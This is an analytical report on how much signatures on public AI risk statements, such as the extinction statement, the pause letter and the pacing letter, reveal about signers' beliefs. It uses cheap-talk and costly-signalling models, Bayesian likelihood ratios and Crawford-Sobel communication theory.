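# What signing an AI risk statement signals: cheap talk and costly commitment

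## What a signature can tell a reader

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and other public figures have signed a series of short public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some only express concern, while others also contain a demand. Most readers cannot judge the technical claims, so they look at who signed.

Two of the best-known statements differ widely in what they commit their signers to. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't require anyone in particular to act, so a minister, a chip designer and the head of an AI company can all sign it and carry on with their work. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, or superintelligence statement,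 calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at thinking until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signers have therefore taken a position on what should happen to an industry.

A reader may learn more from a name under the prohibition, but that depends on what the reader wants to know and on who would have signed each text without believing it.

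### The five statements

Both organisers' immediate aim was to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows that many experts are worried and knows that everyone else knows it too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, had also made a narrower demand before. Signers of its pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

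The other two statements came from inside the industry. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the right-to-warn letter, asked AI companies to protect current and former staff who voice concerns about risk. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the pacing letter, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means to control the speed of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. They did not ask for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* the day after the launch.

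| Statement | Date | What signers ask | Of whom | Who could sign | Signatures (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | A pause of "at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs; governments if the labs do not act | Anyone | 31,810 (3 August 2026) |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | That mitigating the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority" | Nobody named | AI experts and public figures | Over 300 (30 May 2023) |
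| Right-to-warn letter | 4 June 2024 | Four commitments, including no retaliation for "risk-related criticism" | Advanced AI companies | Current and former staff of frontier AI companies | 13 (4 June 2024) |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody named | Anyone | 71,390 (26 July 2026) |
| Pacing letter | 28 July 2026 | Support for building tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | The US government | Employees of frontier AI companies | 1,324 (2 August 2026) |

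Signature totals depend on when they were counted, and some are uncertain. The Center for AI Safety lists names for the extinction statement but gives no total, so the table uses the figure that Fortune (2023) reported on the day of release, which is best read as a minimum. For the pause letter, figures of about 35,000 and 50,000 also circulate, but the organiser's page showed 31,810 more than three years after publication. The 50,000 figure may come from confusion with the superintelligence statement, for which the Center for AI Safety's newsletter gave "over 50,000".

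That statement has the least certain total of the five. Its own site showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute's general site showed 134,015 for the same text. The gap is unexplained, and the table uses the lower figure. The statement's launch date comes from Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but the Institute lists the text under 22 September. The pacing letter's totals differ because it gained signatures quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the list, has 1,134 names on launch day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives 1,324 five days later.

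### Signals, cheap and costly

A signal is an observable act from which a reader infers something the actor knows or intends. A reader can see a signature but can only infer the signer's worry. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, trace the idea in economics to Michael Spence, who in 1973 explained why it might make sense for a student to take a degree in a subject she will never use. Finishing the degree is evidence of ability because the effort would not be worth the reward for people who lack that ability.

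The argument rests on the assumption that people act only when they expect to gain on balance. As a simplification, suppose that researchers are either worried, meaning they think AI gravely dangerous, or unworried. Suppose also that signing a letter does any of them 3 units of harm, say through trouble with an employer. A worried researcher values the chance of changing policy at 5 units, while an unworried one would gain only publicity, worth 1 unit. The worried researcher signs, for a net gain of 2, and the unworried one, who would lose 2, does not. Economists call this outcome separating, meaning that the two groups act differently, so readers can tell them apart by who signed.

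If signing has no cost, worried and unworried researchers both gain by signing, so both sign and a reader can't tell them apart. This outcome, in which both groups act alike, is called pooling. It also happens when the cost is too high. At a cost of 6 units, nobody signs, however worried, and the empty list is just as uninformative. A higher cost therefore doesn't always make signing a better signal.

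In this example the cost was equal and the benefits differed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe the reverse, with equal benefits and unequal costs, and signatures can work that way too. Two executives might earn the same good press from signing a statement, but the one who thinks the text is nonsense must then defend it in interviews and explain it to colleagues who know his real opinion, which is more tiresome than defending a view he holds. In both cases, signing separates worried people from unworried people only if it leaves the worried better off and the unworried worse off.

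A costly signal is an act whose burden is worth bearing only, or mainly, for people who hold the belief it conveys. Cheap talk is a message that takes no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. It can still be informative. When a dinner guest says she is allergic to nuts, her host believes her because she has no reason to lie. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, following the economist Joseph Farrell, say cheap talk fails when people do have a reason to lie. Bare assertions then lose their credibility, and listeners dismiss honest people along with everyone else.

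### How far a reader should move

Real signatures fall somewhere between clean separation and complete pooling. Plenty of worried people never sign anything, and some unworried people sign to oblige a friend. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers these mixed cases. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

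posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds, before seeing the signature, that a person is worried, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a worried person is to sign as an unworried one.

Suppose a reader starts with a probability of one half that a signatory is worried about AI risk, which is odds of 1 to 1. If worried people are twice as likely to sign as unworried people, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the signature raises the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to two thirds. A ratio of 10 would raise the probability to about 91%. In the pooling case, both groups are equally likely to sign, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at one half.

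How much a reader learns from a signature also depends on what they already believed about the signer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had signed the extinction statement and endorsed the right-to-warn letter before he signed the superintelligence statement. A reader who was already 95% sure that Bengio was worried, and who gave the new signature a likelihood ratio of 2, would move only to about 97%. The same signature from someone new to the debate would move the reader much further.

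The rule uses only the ratio, so a short list of signatures is not in itself evidence of sincerity. If 2% of worried people and 1% of unworried people sign, the ratio is 2, the same as at 80% and 40%. But a missing name means different things in these two cases. In the first, the ratio for not signing is 98 to 99, so a reader should ignore a missing name. In the second, it is 20 to 60, which lowers a prior of one half to one quarter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions that leaders from Meta had not signed. How much that absence should count depends on how likely a worried Meta executive was to sign, and therefore on whether anyone had asked.

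All this assumes that the people on a list put themselves there. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters had added false names after the text leaked early. It said that it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine. Even a few forged names make a signature weaker evidence of worry. Suppose 10% of worried people and 1% of unworried people sign, a ratio of 10, and pranksters then add the names of another 1% of each group. The percentages become 11 and 2, and the ratio drops to 5.5. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which helps protect the ratio.

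### Belief, danger and conduct

So far, this report has treated a signature as evidence of whether the signer is worried. Readers often also want to know how dangerous AI is and what the signer will do. A signature can be good evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another.

A signature most directly signals belief in the text, but a reader still has to work out which belief. The pause letter has several paragraphs, with claims about propaganda, jobs, auditing and liability. Most signatories first saw it when the Future of Life Institute asked them to sign, and the Institute conceded that not all of them agreed with everything in it. Signers can also interpret a short text differently. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the call for a prohibition but described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists,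 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, while other signers presumably meant a ban.

A signature on the pacing letter is decent evidence that the signer thinks preparation is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the signer is afraid. thezvi inferred too much when he took the letter to show "unmistakably" that many employees of the big labs expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. In the same essay, he praised the drafters for wording that lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. If the wording does that, the signatures cannot be unmistakable evidence of terror. One signer he quotes, Dean Ball of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing AI down would ever be necessary and wanted a plan in case it was.

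The danger itself is one step further away, since a signature bears on it only through the signer's belief, and beliefs can be wrong. Some invented numbers show how much is lost on the way. Let a given expert be worried with probability 0.8 if AI is in fact gravely dangerous and 0.4 if it is not. Let worried experts sign half the time and unworried ones a tenth of the time. As evidence of worry, a signature then has a ratio of 5. To get its ratio as evidence of danger, add up the two routes to a signature in each case:

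- if AI is gravely dangerous: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42
- if it is not: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

The ratio is about 1.6. Even if signatures were perfectly sincere, so that every worried expert signed and no unworried expert did, it would rise only to 2, because that is the ratio for the expert's own judgement in this example. Making signatures more costly therefore cannot make them better evidence than the opinions behind them. A reader also cannot multiply together a ratio of 1.6 for every name on the list, because that would require the signers to have formed their opinions independently, and they read the same papers and talk to each other.

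Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the extinction statement while their companies were building the systems it concerns. This did not contradict the statement, which doesn't say what signers should do. Readers who took the signatures as a forecast that the three companies would slow down were adding their own assumption. Signers can also act in line with a statement they don't believe. A politician who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated may sign a popular statement and later vote for the matching bill because voters now expect it of her.

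### Specificity, and who has to act

The Center for AI Safety contrasted its own statement, which was meant to establish a consensus about risk, with the pause letter, which called for "a specific policy on a clear time frame". A text is more specific the more exactly it states what must be done, who must do it, by what date, at what threshold the demand starts or stops applying, and how compliance will be checked. A text can state some of these exactly and omit the rest, so "vague" and "specific" are poor labels for whole statements.

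The extinction statement has none of the five, because almost any act could serve the aim of "mitigating" a risk. The superintelligence statement specifies a clear act, a prohibition, but no actor or date. The prohibition could come from national parliaments, a treaty body or the companies themselves. The pacing letter names the US government as the actor, but the act is vague, since supporting an international effort could mean funding it or holding a summit.

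Thresholds are the hardest part to get right. Power has no agreed unit, so "more powerful than GPT-4" is not an exact threshold. Within days, the Future of Life Institute had to suggest that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some amount of computation, but it did not name the amount. The Institute has also used two definitions of superintelligence. On the statement's site, the term covers AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release by Hardin says "most" such tasks. A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the other. The conditions for lifting the prohibition include no numbers, so two signers could accept the same wording but disagree about whether 70% of scientists would make a broad consensus.

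Ways to check compliance are even rarer. Signers of the pause letter wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", with outside experts auditing the resulting safety rules, but they didn't specify how to verify it. The right-to-warn letter doesn't provide for an inspector, but a departing employee can largely check one of its demands herself by reading her contract to see whether it forbids her to criticise the company.

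Even a specific demand on others differs from a self-binding pledge, which states what the signer will or will not do. "Labs should pause" is a demand, while "I will resign if my employer trains a model above this size before an outside audit" is a pledge that a reader could later catch the signer breaking. Most AI risk statements are demands on others, including newer ones such as Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, whose signers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

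The difference can be hard to see when the signer belongs to the group that would have to act. Amodei signed the pacing letter as head of Anthropic, but its request is addressed to the US government, and he promised nothing on Anthropic's behalf by signing. Similarly, a lab head who signed the pause letter could have kept training until the others stopped and still claimed to be consistent with the letter, because its signers wanted a pause that would "include all key actors".

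Of the five statements, only the right-to-warn letter contains something like a pledge. Its signers, some of them anonymous, ask companies not to punish staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. In return, they accept that people should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, once one exists. The signers are therefore making a commitment about their own behaviour, but it applies only if the companies choose to create such a channel.

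## The case that a vague statement is cheap talk

The executives who signed the extinction statement made no such commitment, and many of them had not signed the pause letter, which asked for something definite, about ten weeks earlier. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and did not sign it, but he later signed a 22-word sentence with no technical content. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the sentence appealed to signatories because it made the technology sound powerful while avoiding "any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders’ future options". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, gave Meyer's magazine a more innocent reason for keeping it short, which was that in a longer text "people might object to small details".

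The statement Altman signed was so vague that nothing he did later could show he hadn't meant it. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to make the largest AI companies document and review a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, large parts of the tech sector fought even that, and an OpenAI executive warned that the bill might slow progress. Someone can think extinction risk should be a global priority and still consider SB 1047 a bad law, but if Altman had signed a call for mandatory safety reviews, he would have had to explain his company's opposition.

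Altman could have been sincerely afraid of AI when he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but not that year's letter calling for a six-month pause. He might believe that AI could kill everyone and also that a pause would achieve nothing, because nobody could enforce it. The cheap-talk argument doesn't require that he lied, only that he would probably have signed the statement even if he hadn't believed it.

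### Reasons to sign without being afraid

An executive who doesn't fear AI may still warn about it as a way to advertise it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this explanation but fairly summarizes its logic, which is that software that could exterminate humanity can surely handle a company's paperwork. The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks that AI companies' value depends on a general sense that the future is arriving fast, so the industry needs a regular supply of astonishing news, which open letters help to provide. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He argues that the companies should stop work if they believe the warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money. His argument leaves out executives who believe the warnings but expect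 a rival to build the same thing if they stop.

Another possible motive is regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes how this could happen. Public anxiety pushes lawmakers to act, but they lack the expertise, so they turn to the leading companies for help. A statement that proposes no rules is useful for this purpose because the signers can supply the rules later.

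When the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, warned that the executives on the list had proposed regulations that "would further cement their power". They guessed that most of the signers thought runaway AI was still some way off, since otherwise the executives ought to shut down their data centres at once, but they did not accuse the signers of faking. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote more bluntly, in a post that Futurism quoted, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

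A company that wants regulation for the sake of capture may still oppose a particular bill, because it wants rules that hurt somebody else. SB 1047's duties fell on the largest companies, so OpenAI's opposition fits this explanation about as well as it fits sincere fear combined with doubts about that bill.

An executive might also sign to protect himself from later blame. If something terrible happens, he can say he warned everyone, and if nothing does, few people will remember the warning. A vague warning works best for this because it doesn't specify what he should have done. This motive is hard to test, since nobody is likely to admit it.

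Some critics raised objections that would stand even if every signer were sincerely afraid of AI. Emily Bender, a computational linguist whom Meyer quoted, wanted people to worry about "real harms" from companies rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Her complaint is about where the public's attention goes, not the signers' motives.

### How much the executives' signatures reveal

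These motives matter because worried executives have them too. Let *q* be the probability that advertising, capture or cover would be enough to make an executive sign, whether or not he is worried. Let *f* be the probability that fear alone would be enough for a worried one. Unworried executives then sign with probability *q*, and worried ones with probability *q* + *f*(1 − *q*), because fear makes a difference only where the other motives have failed. Dividing the second by the first gives:

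likelihood ratio = 1 + *f*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Suppose that *f* is 0.6 and that each of the three selfish motives has an independent 40% chance of being enough. Then *q* is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, and the ratio is about 1.17. A reader who started at 50% would move to 54%. Even if fear were enough for every worried executive, the ratio would rise only to 1.28. As *q* approaches 1, the ratio also approaches 1, however sincere the worried signers are.

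The names on the extinction statement suggest that *q* was high. The Center for AI Safety lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the chief executives of Inflection AI and Stability AI, and the chief technology officer of Microsoft. Suppose that half of all AI company heads were worried and that 90% of all heads signed. Even if every worried head signed, at least 80% of the unworried ones must have signed too, so the ratio could not exceed 1.25. The true rate depends on whom the Center asked, but readers can't learn much about any one leader from a list that includes most of the industry's leaders.

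Meta is the exception, since none of its leaders signed and LeCun said publicly that he wasn't worried. Meta, too, had AI to advertise and a reputation to protect, so those motives evidently weren't enough to make its leaders sign. But Meta favoured releasing its models openly, and The Decoder reported that LeCun later accused companies like Anthropic of stoking fear to get rules that would disadvantage open models. Meta's leaders may have held back because they weren't afraid, or because a public scare was bad for their business.

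### The same charge against the pacing letter

In July 2026 the pacing letter met similar objections, although it names an actor and a purpose. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described its language as "notably careful and slightly vague". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the complaints. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, mocked the signers for asking the government to stop them from doing their jobs. Samira Khan accused them of signalling moral superiority, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to the two leading labs seeking constraints on a whole sector. In China, Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported a suspicion that the front-runners had lost ground and wanted to change the rules.

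By the day of the petition's launch, Altman had moved closer to the idea of a slowdown. He said that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. He also called the petition "very important" and said that OpenAI had been involved in its "language", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. But in 2023 Altman had asked where a pause should fall, and the petition doesn't say where either. In September, after Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to pace itself, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* argued that "pacing" can mean almost anything "until somebody attaches a calendar to it".

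The critics are right that a signature on the pacing letter doesn't show whether the signer wants AI to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose comment thezvi reprints, also signed, and he believes humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Readers can tell their positions apart only because both men added comments.

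Vague wording can also hide how worried the signers are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic by default, accused the pacing letter's signers of understating the danger. He suspected that readers would take "address emerging risks" to mean security breaches like the recent ones, while signers meant machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, though he approved of it. If Soares is right, many signers are more worried than the text suggests, which is the opposite of what the cynics assume.

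Commercial motives also explain less here than they do for the executives in 2023. By a count that thezvi reproduces, 546 of about 5,600 Anthropic employees and 350 of about 10,500 OpenAI employees had signed by the evening of the launch. Most of their colleagues also stood to gain from hype or friendly rules but did not sign, so those gains alone can't explain who did, though some colleagues may not have seen the letter. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg publicly attacked the thinking behind the campaign on launch day, as Huxiu reported, but his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed.

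Robert O'Callahan, himself a signer, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. His assurance is also cheap talk, but unlike most readers, he has presumably heard some of these people discuss AI in private.

### Signers with nothing to sell

Advertising poorly explains why Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, signed the extinction statement. It is an even weaker explanation for the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed despite having a reason not to. When Meyer asked why he would risk drawing attention away from the climate emergency, McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings decades earlier and hoped it would deal with one of these dangers in time.

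Academics have interests of their own, since alarming forecasts can bring them grants and invitations. Professors who disagree about AI can also sign the same vague text. Karpf's example is *We Must Act Now*, a 2026 letter about AI and the economy from nearly 200 economists and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates. Its signers say that AI may become much more powerful, that this could transform the economy, and that economists and policymakers must act now to understand and steer the change. Karpf called it "a request for research funding". Few economists would object to such a request, and he notes that several of the laureates are sceptics.

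The extinction statement is just as vague about what to do, but it makes a stronger claim about the danger. A professor who thought extinction by AI was a ridiculous idea would have little to gain from publicly ranking it with nuclear war. If each selfish motive had only a 5% chance of being enough to make an academic sign, *q* would be about 0.14. With *f* still at 0.6, the ratio would be about 4.6, and the reader who started at 50% would move to 82%.

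Even critics of the statement took its academic signers seriously. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't understand the extinction argument, but he wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that scientists he really respected had signed. An AI professor quoted in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* wanted the statement to be more specific, but counted the signers he had met among the most "reputable and solid scientists" in the field.

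Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Fear is evidently common among people with no AI company to promote. Alexander even says that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, but the figures he cites don't compare the two groups. He also counts Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google only weeks before he signed, as an outsider.

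### What a warning costs the company

An executive's signature would be better evidence if calling AI deadly hurt his business, because unworried executives would then have a reason not to sign. Most companies avoid describing their products as lethal. One reader of Newport's essay pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew their products were dangerous and worked hard to conceal it. The comparison is imperfect because warming the planet doesn't make petrol more attractive to buyers, while a machine that could outwit humanity sounds capable of useful work.

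Regulators can hurt a company that has a reputation for danger. Nolan reports that in 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after US officials found that it had similar capabilities. But the officials were reacting to what the models could do, not to the 2023 statement, and an executive deciding whether to sign that statement could hardly have predicted these particular losses.

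The legal risk was probably small as well. A plaintiff's lawyer could cite a signature to show that a company's head knew AI was dangerous, but the statement mentions no product, and the only AI harm it mentions is extinction, which no one could sue over. Customers also had little opportunity to punish a signer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, so a nervous buyer who switched between them would still be buying from a company whose head had signed. Even if these risks had cut *q* from 0.78 to 0.5 for unworried executives without discouraging worried ones, the ratio would have risen only to about 1.8.

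What executives said before they had companies to promote is better evidence of what they believe. Alexander links to an October 2013 record of Amodei debating superintelligence strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, when Amodei did not work in tech. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei already hoped that rival AI organisations would cooperate on safety. A plan to sell Anthropic's products can't explain either conversation. In a later essay, Newport also offered an explanation closer to sincerity than to marketing, blaming the labs' "ideological commitments to superintelligence".

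This is a good answer to the claim that Amodei is pretending, but it doesn't answer the cheap-talk charge. A reader who knew about 2013 was already convinced that he was worried, and one who didn't could learn very little from seeing his name next to those of his competitors. The charge is strong against the company heads who signed the extinction statement, weak against the academics, and weakest against those like McKibben, whose own cause competes with AI for attention. The employees who signed the pacing letter are somewhere in between, since their signatures are some evidence of concern but little evidence of whether they want AI to slow down.

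## The case that a statement can inform without costing anything

The company heads' signatures were poor evidence of worry because unworried executives also had reasons to sign. Having to sacrifice more might have deterred those executives, but so would having nothing to gain. If only worried people want readers to worry, readers can believe the signatories even when signing requires no sacrifice.

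*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, whose employer wants to give her a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she isn't. In the first example Sally wants the same thing, because the wrong job would leave her either bored or overwhelmed, so she says how able she is and the employer believes her. In the second she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better and her work is hard to monitor. She would then claim to be able whether or not she was, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. The examples differ only in Sally's interests, since talk is free in both.

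Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. In their view, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" By this test, the extinction statement is close to self-signalling for academics, since those who doubt the danger gain little from alarm, but not for an executive who profits from alarm whether or not the danger is real. Many experts presumably fall in between, wanting readers to worry a little more than the evidence warrants but not to panic over nothing.

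### What a biased expert can credibly convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this mixed case, in which the two sides' interests partly align. In its model, applied to AI, an expert knows how dangerous the technology is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a minister considers every value equally likely. The expert sends a free message that the minister can't check. The minister then decides how strictly to regulate, also on a scale from 0 to 1. He wants strictness to equal the danger, while she wants it to exceed the danger by an amount *b*, her bias, which both of them know. If the danger is *θ* and the minister chooses *a*, his loss is (*a* − *θ*)² and hers is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)².

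With a bias of 0.1, the expert can't credibly give an exact figure. If the minister believed every number, an expert who knew the danger to be 0.5 would report 0.6. If he learned to subtract 0.1, she would report 0.7, and a larger discount would lead her to inflate further. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, this rules out only precise messages. If the minister distinguishes only a few broad messages, the expert may prefer to tell the truth, because even the smallest exaggeration available would overstate the danger by more than she wants.

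Suppose there are two messages, "low" and "high", with a border at *x*. A minister who hears "low" knows only that the danger lies between 0 and *x*, so he chooses the midpoint, *x*/2. After "high" he chooses (1 + *x*)/2. For the border to hold, an expert who knows that the danger is exactly *x* must be indifferent between the two responses, which means that her own ideal, *x* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

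*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, so *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

At *b* = 0.1 the border is 0.3, and the minister responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. An expert who knows that the danger is 0.29 would like strictness of 0.39. That is 0.24 from the response to "low" and 0.26 from the response to "high", so she truthfully says "low". She wants to exaggerate, but saying "high" would overshoot. At *b* = 0.25 the border reaches zero, and from there on every expert says "high" and the minister learns nothing from the message.

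With more messages, the same balance must hold at every border. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows that each border must then equal twice the one before it, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the interval below it. If the first has length *L*, then *N* intervals fill the scale when *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* messages are possible only if

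2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

At *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two. The table gives the limit for other biases and shows how much the best free messages reduce the minister's expected loss compared with hearing nothing.

| Expert's bias *b* | Most messages possible | Borders between them | Cut in the minister's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
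| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A single word of cheap talk from an expert with a moderate bias can thus remove well over half of the minister's expected loss. The expert also gains, because with losses of this kind both sides prefer the more informative arrangement. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such arrangements exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

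### A defence of vagueness

The top interval is always the widest, so an expert who leans towards alarm can reassure fairly precisely, but her warnings have to be broad. Hendrycks defended the extinction statement's wording by saying that people might object to small details, and this limit on warnings gives a second defence. Signing or not signing amounts to two messages, and readers couldn't believe more than two from experts with a bias of 0.1.

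Asking signers for a number would not have helped. Every expert would have wanted to report slightly more danger than she believed there was, so the minister could have inferred only "above 0.3" from any high figure. The same is true of a costless demand, since "regulate at 0.8" means no more than "high" in the model. If signing the pause letter had cost nothing, a minister would have learned no more about the danger from its call for a six-month pause than from a sentence of general alarm, at least if the signers had this bias.

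This defence doesn't cover every vague text. At a bias of 0.25, a warning conveys no information, however vague or detailed it is. An executive who would probably sign for advertising, capture or cover, whatever he believed, resembles an expert with a large *b*, so under the model the cynics are right about him. Critics and defenders of cheap talk can accept the same mathematics and still disagree about how biased the signers are.

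Readers may not even know the direction of a company head's bias. He has a positive *b* if he hopes that strict rules will hurt his competitors, but a negative one if he wants to be left alone. A negative *b* reverses the pattern, so that his statements can convey fine degrees of alarm but only broad reassurance. A minister who can't tell which motive dominates doesn't know where to put the borders between messages, and the standard model doesn't help him because it assumes that *b* is common knowledge.

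Even a heavily biased speaker may make credible comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who wants to sell one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer learns nothing from her praise of either, but she has no reason to lie about which is better. In the example, telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a campaigner who wants as much attention for AI as possible might credibly say whether misuse or loss of control worries him more. The extinction statement contains no such ranking. Wolitzky admits that the idea is also fragile, because even a slight preference between the two options may determine what the speaker says.

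### Statements against interest

A speaker with a known bias is most believable when she says the opposite of what her bias would suggest. Suppose the minister ignores experts and sets strictness at 0.5. An expert with a bias of 0.1 who knows that AI is harmless would like strictness of 0.1, so she is 0.4 away from her ideal. If she could convince him that the danger was zero, he would choose 0 and the gap would shrink to 0.1. She therefore wants to tell him the truth, and he has good reason to believe her, since an alarmist gains nothing by understating the danger.

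For an AI company, the equivalent confession is that its technology is very dangerous. This is the best argument for taking the executives' signatures seriously, but it holds only if the company wants lighter rules than the danger warrants. Newport, who accuses the companies of frightening people for money, would say that the executives were speaking in their own interest. A reader who thinks that alarm loses customers and invites regulators would conclude that they were speaking against it.

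The argument works better for people whose interests are easier to identify. McKibben's signature went against the interests of his own cause. Andrew Ng's remark that scientists he respected had signed also deserved some weight, because he was arguing against the statement at the time. The interests of employees who signed the pacing letter are harder to identify. Those who own shares in their companies could lose money if research slows down, but shares in the leading companies might rise if the rules mainly held back their rivals.

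Readers who want to predict conduct also need to ask whether a statement is self-committing, which Farrell and Rabin define as giving the speaker, once believed, an incentive to carry it out. They imagine one of two competing firms saying, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If the firms will meet often enough in future, each may do best by keeping the bargain, so the offer can be self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also wants its rival to cut back. The head of an AI company who offers to slow down if the others do is in a similar position. The offer might start a real agreement, and Farrell and Rabin suspect that such talk often helps, but a reader can't infer from it that he intends to slow down.

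### Ten thousand signatures

So far the argument has considered only one expert. A long list of signatures may not make up for each one being weak evidence, although many votes can in an election. If ten thousand experts each had independent evidence that pointed the right way 52% of the time, and each voted accordingly, the majority would almost always be right.

Turnout in an election produces a result under a fixed rule, but a policy maker decides what a petition means, and potential signers know this. In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) proved that if each person's information is too imprecise, a petition can't pool it, no matter how many informed people there are and even if their conflict with the policy maker is small. If the information is precise enough relative to the size of the conflict, a petition can pool all of it as the population grows.

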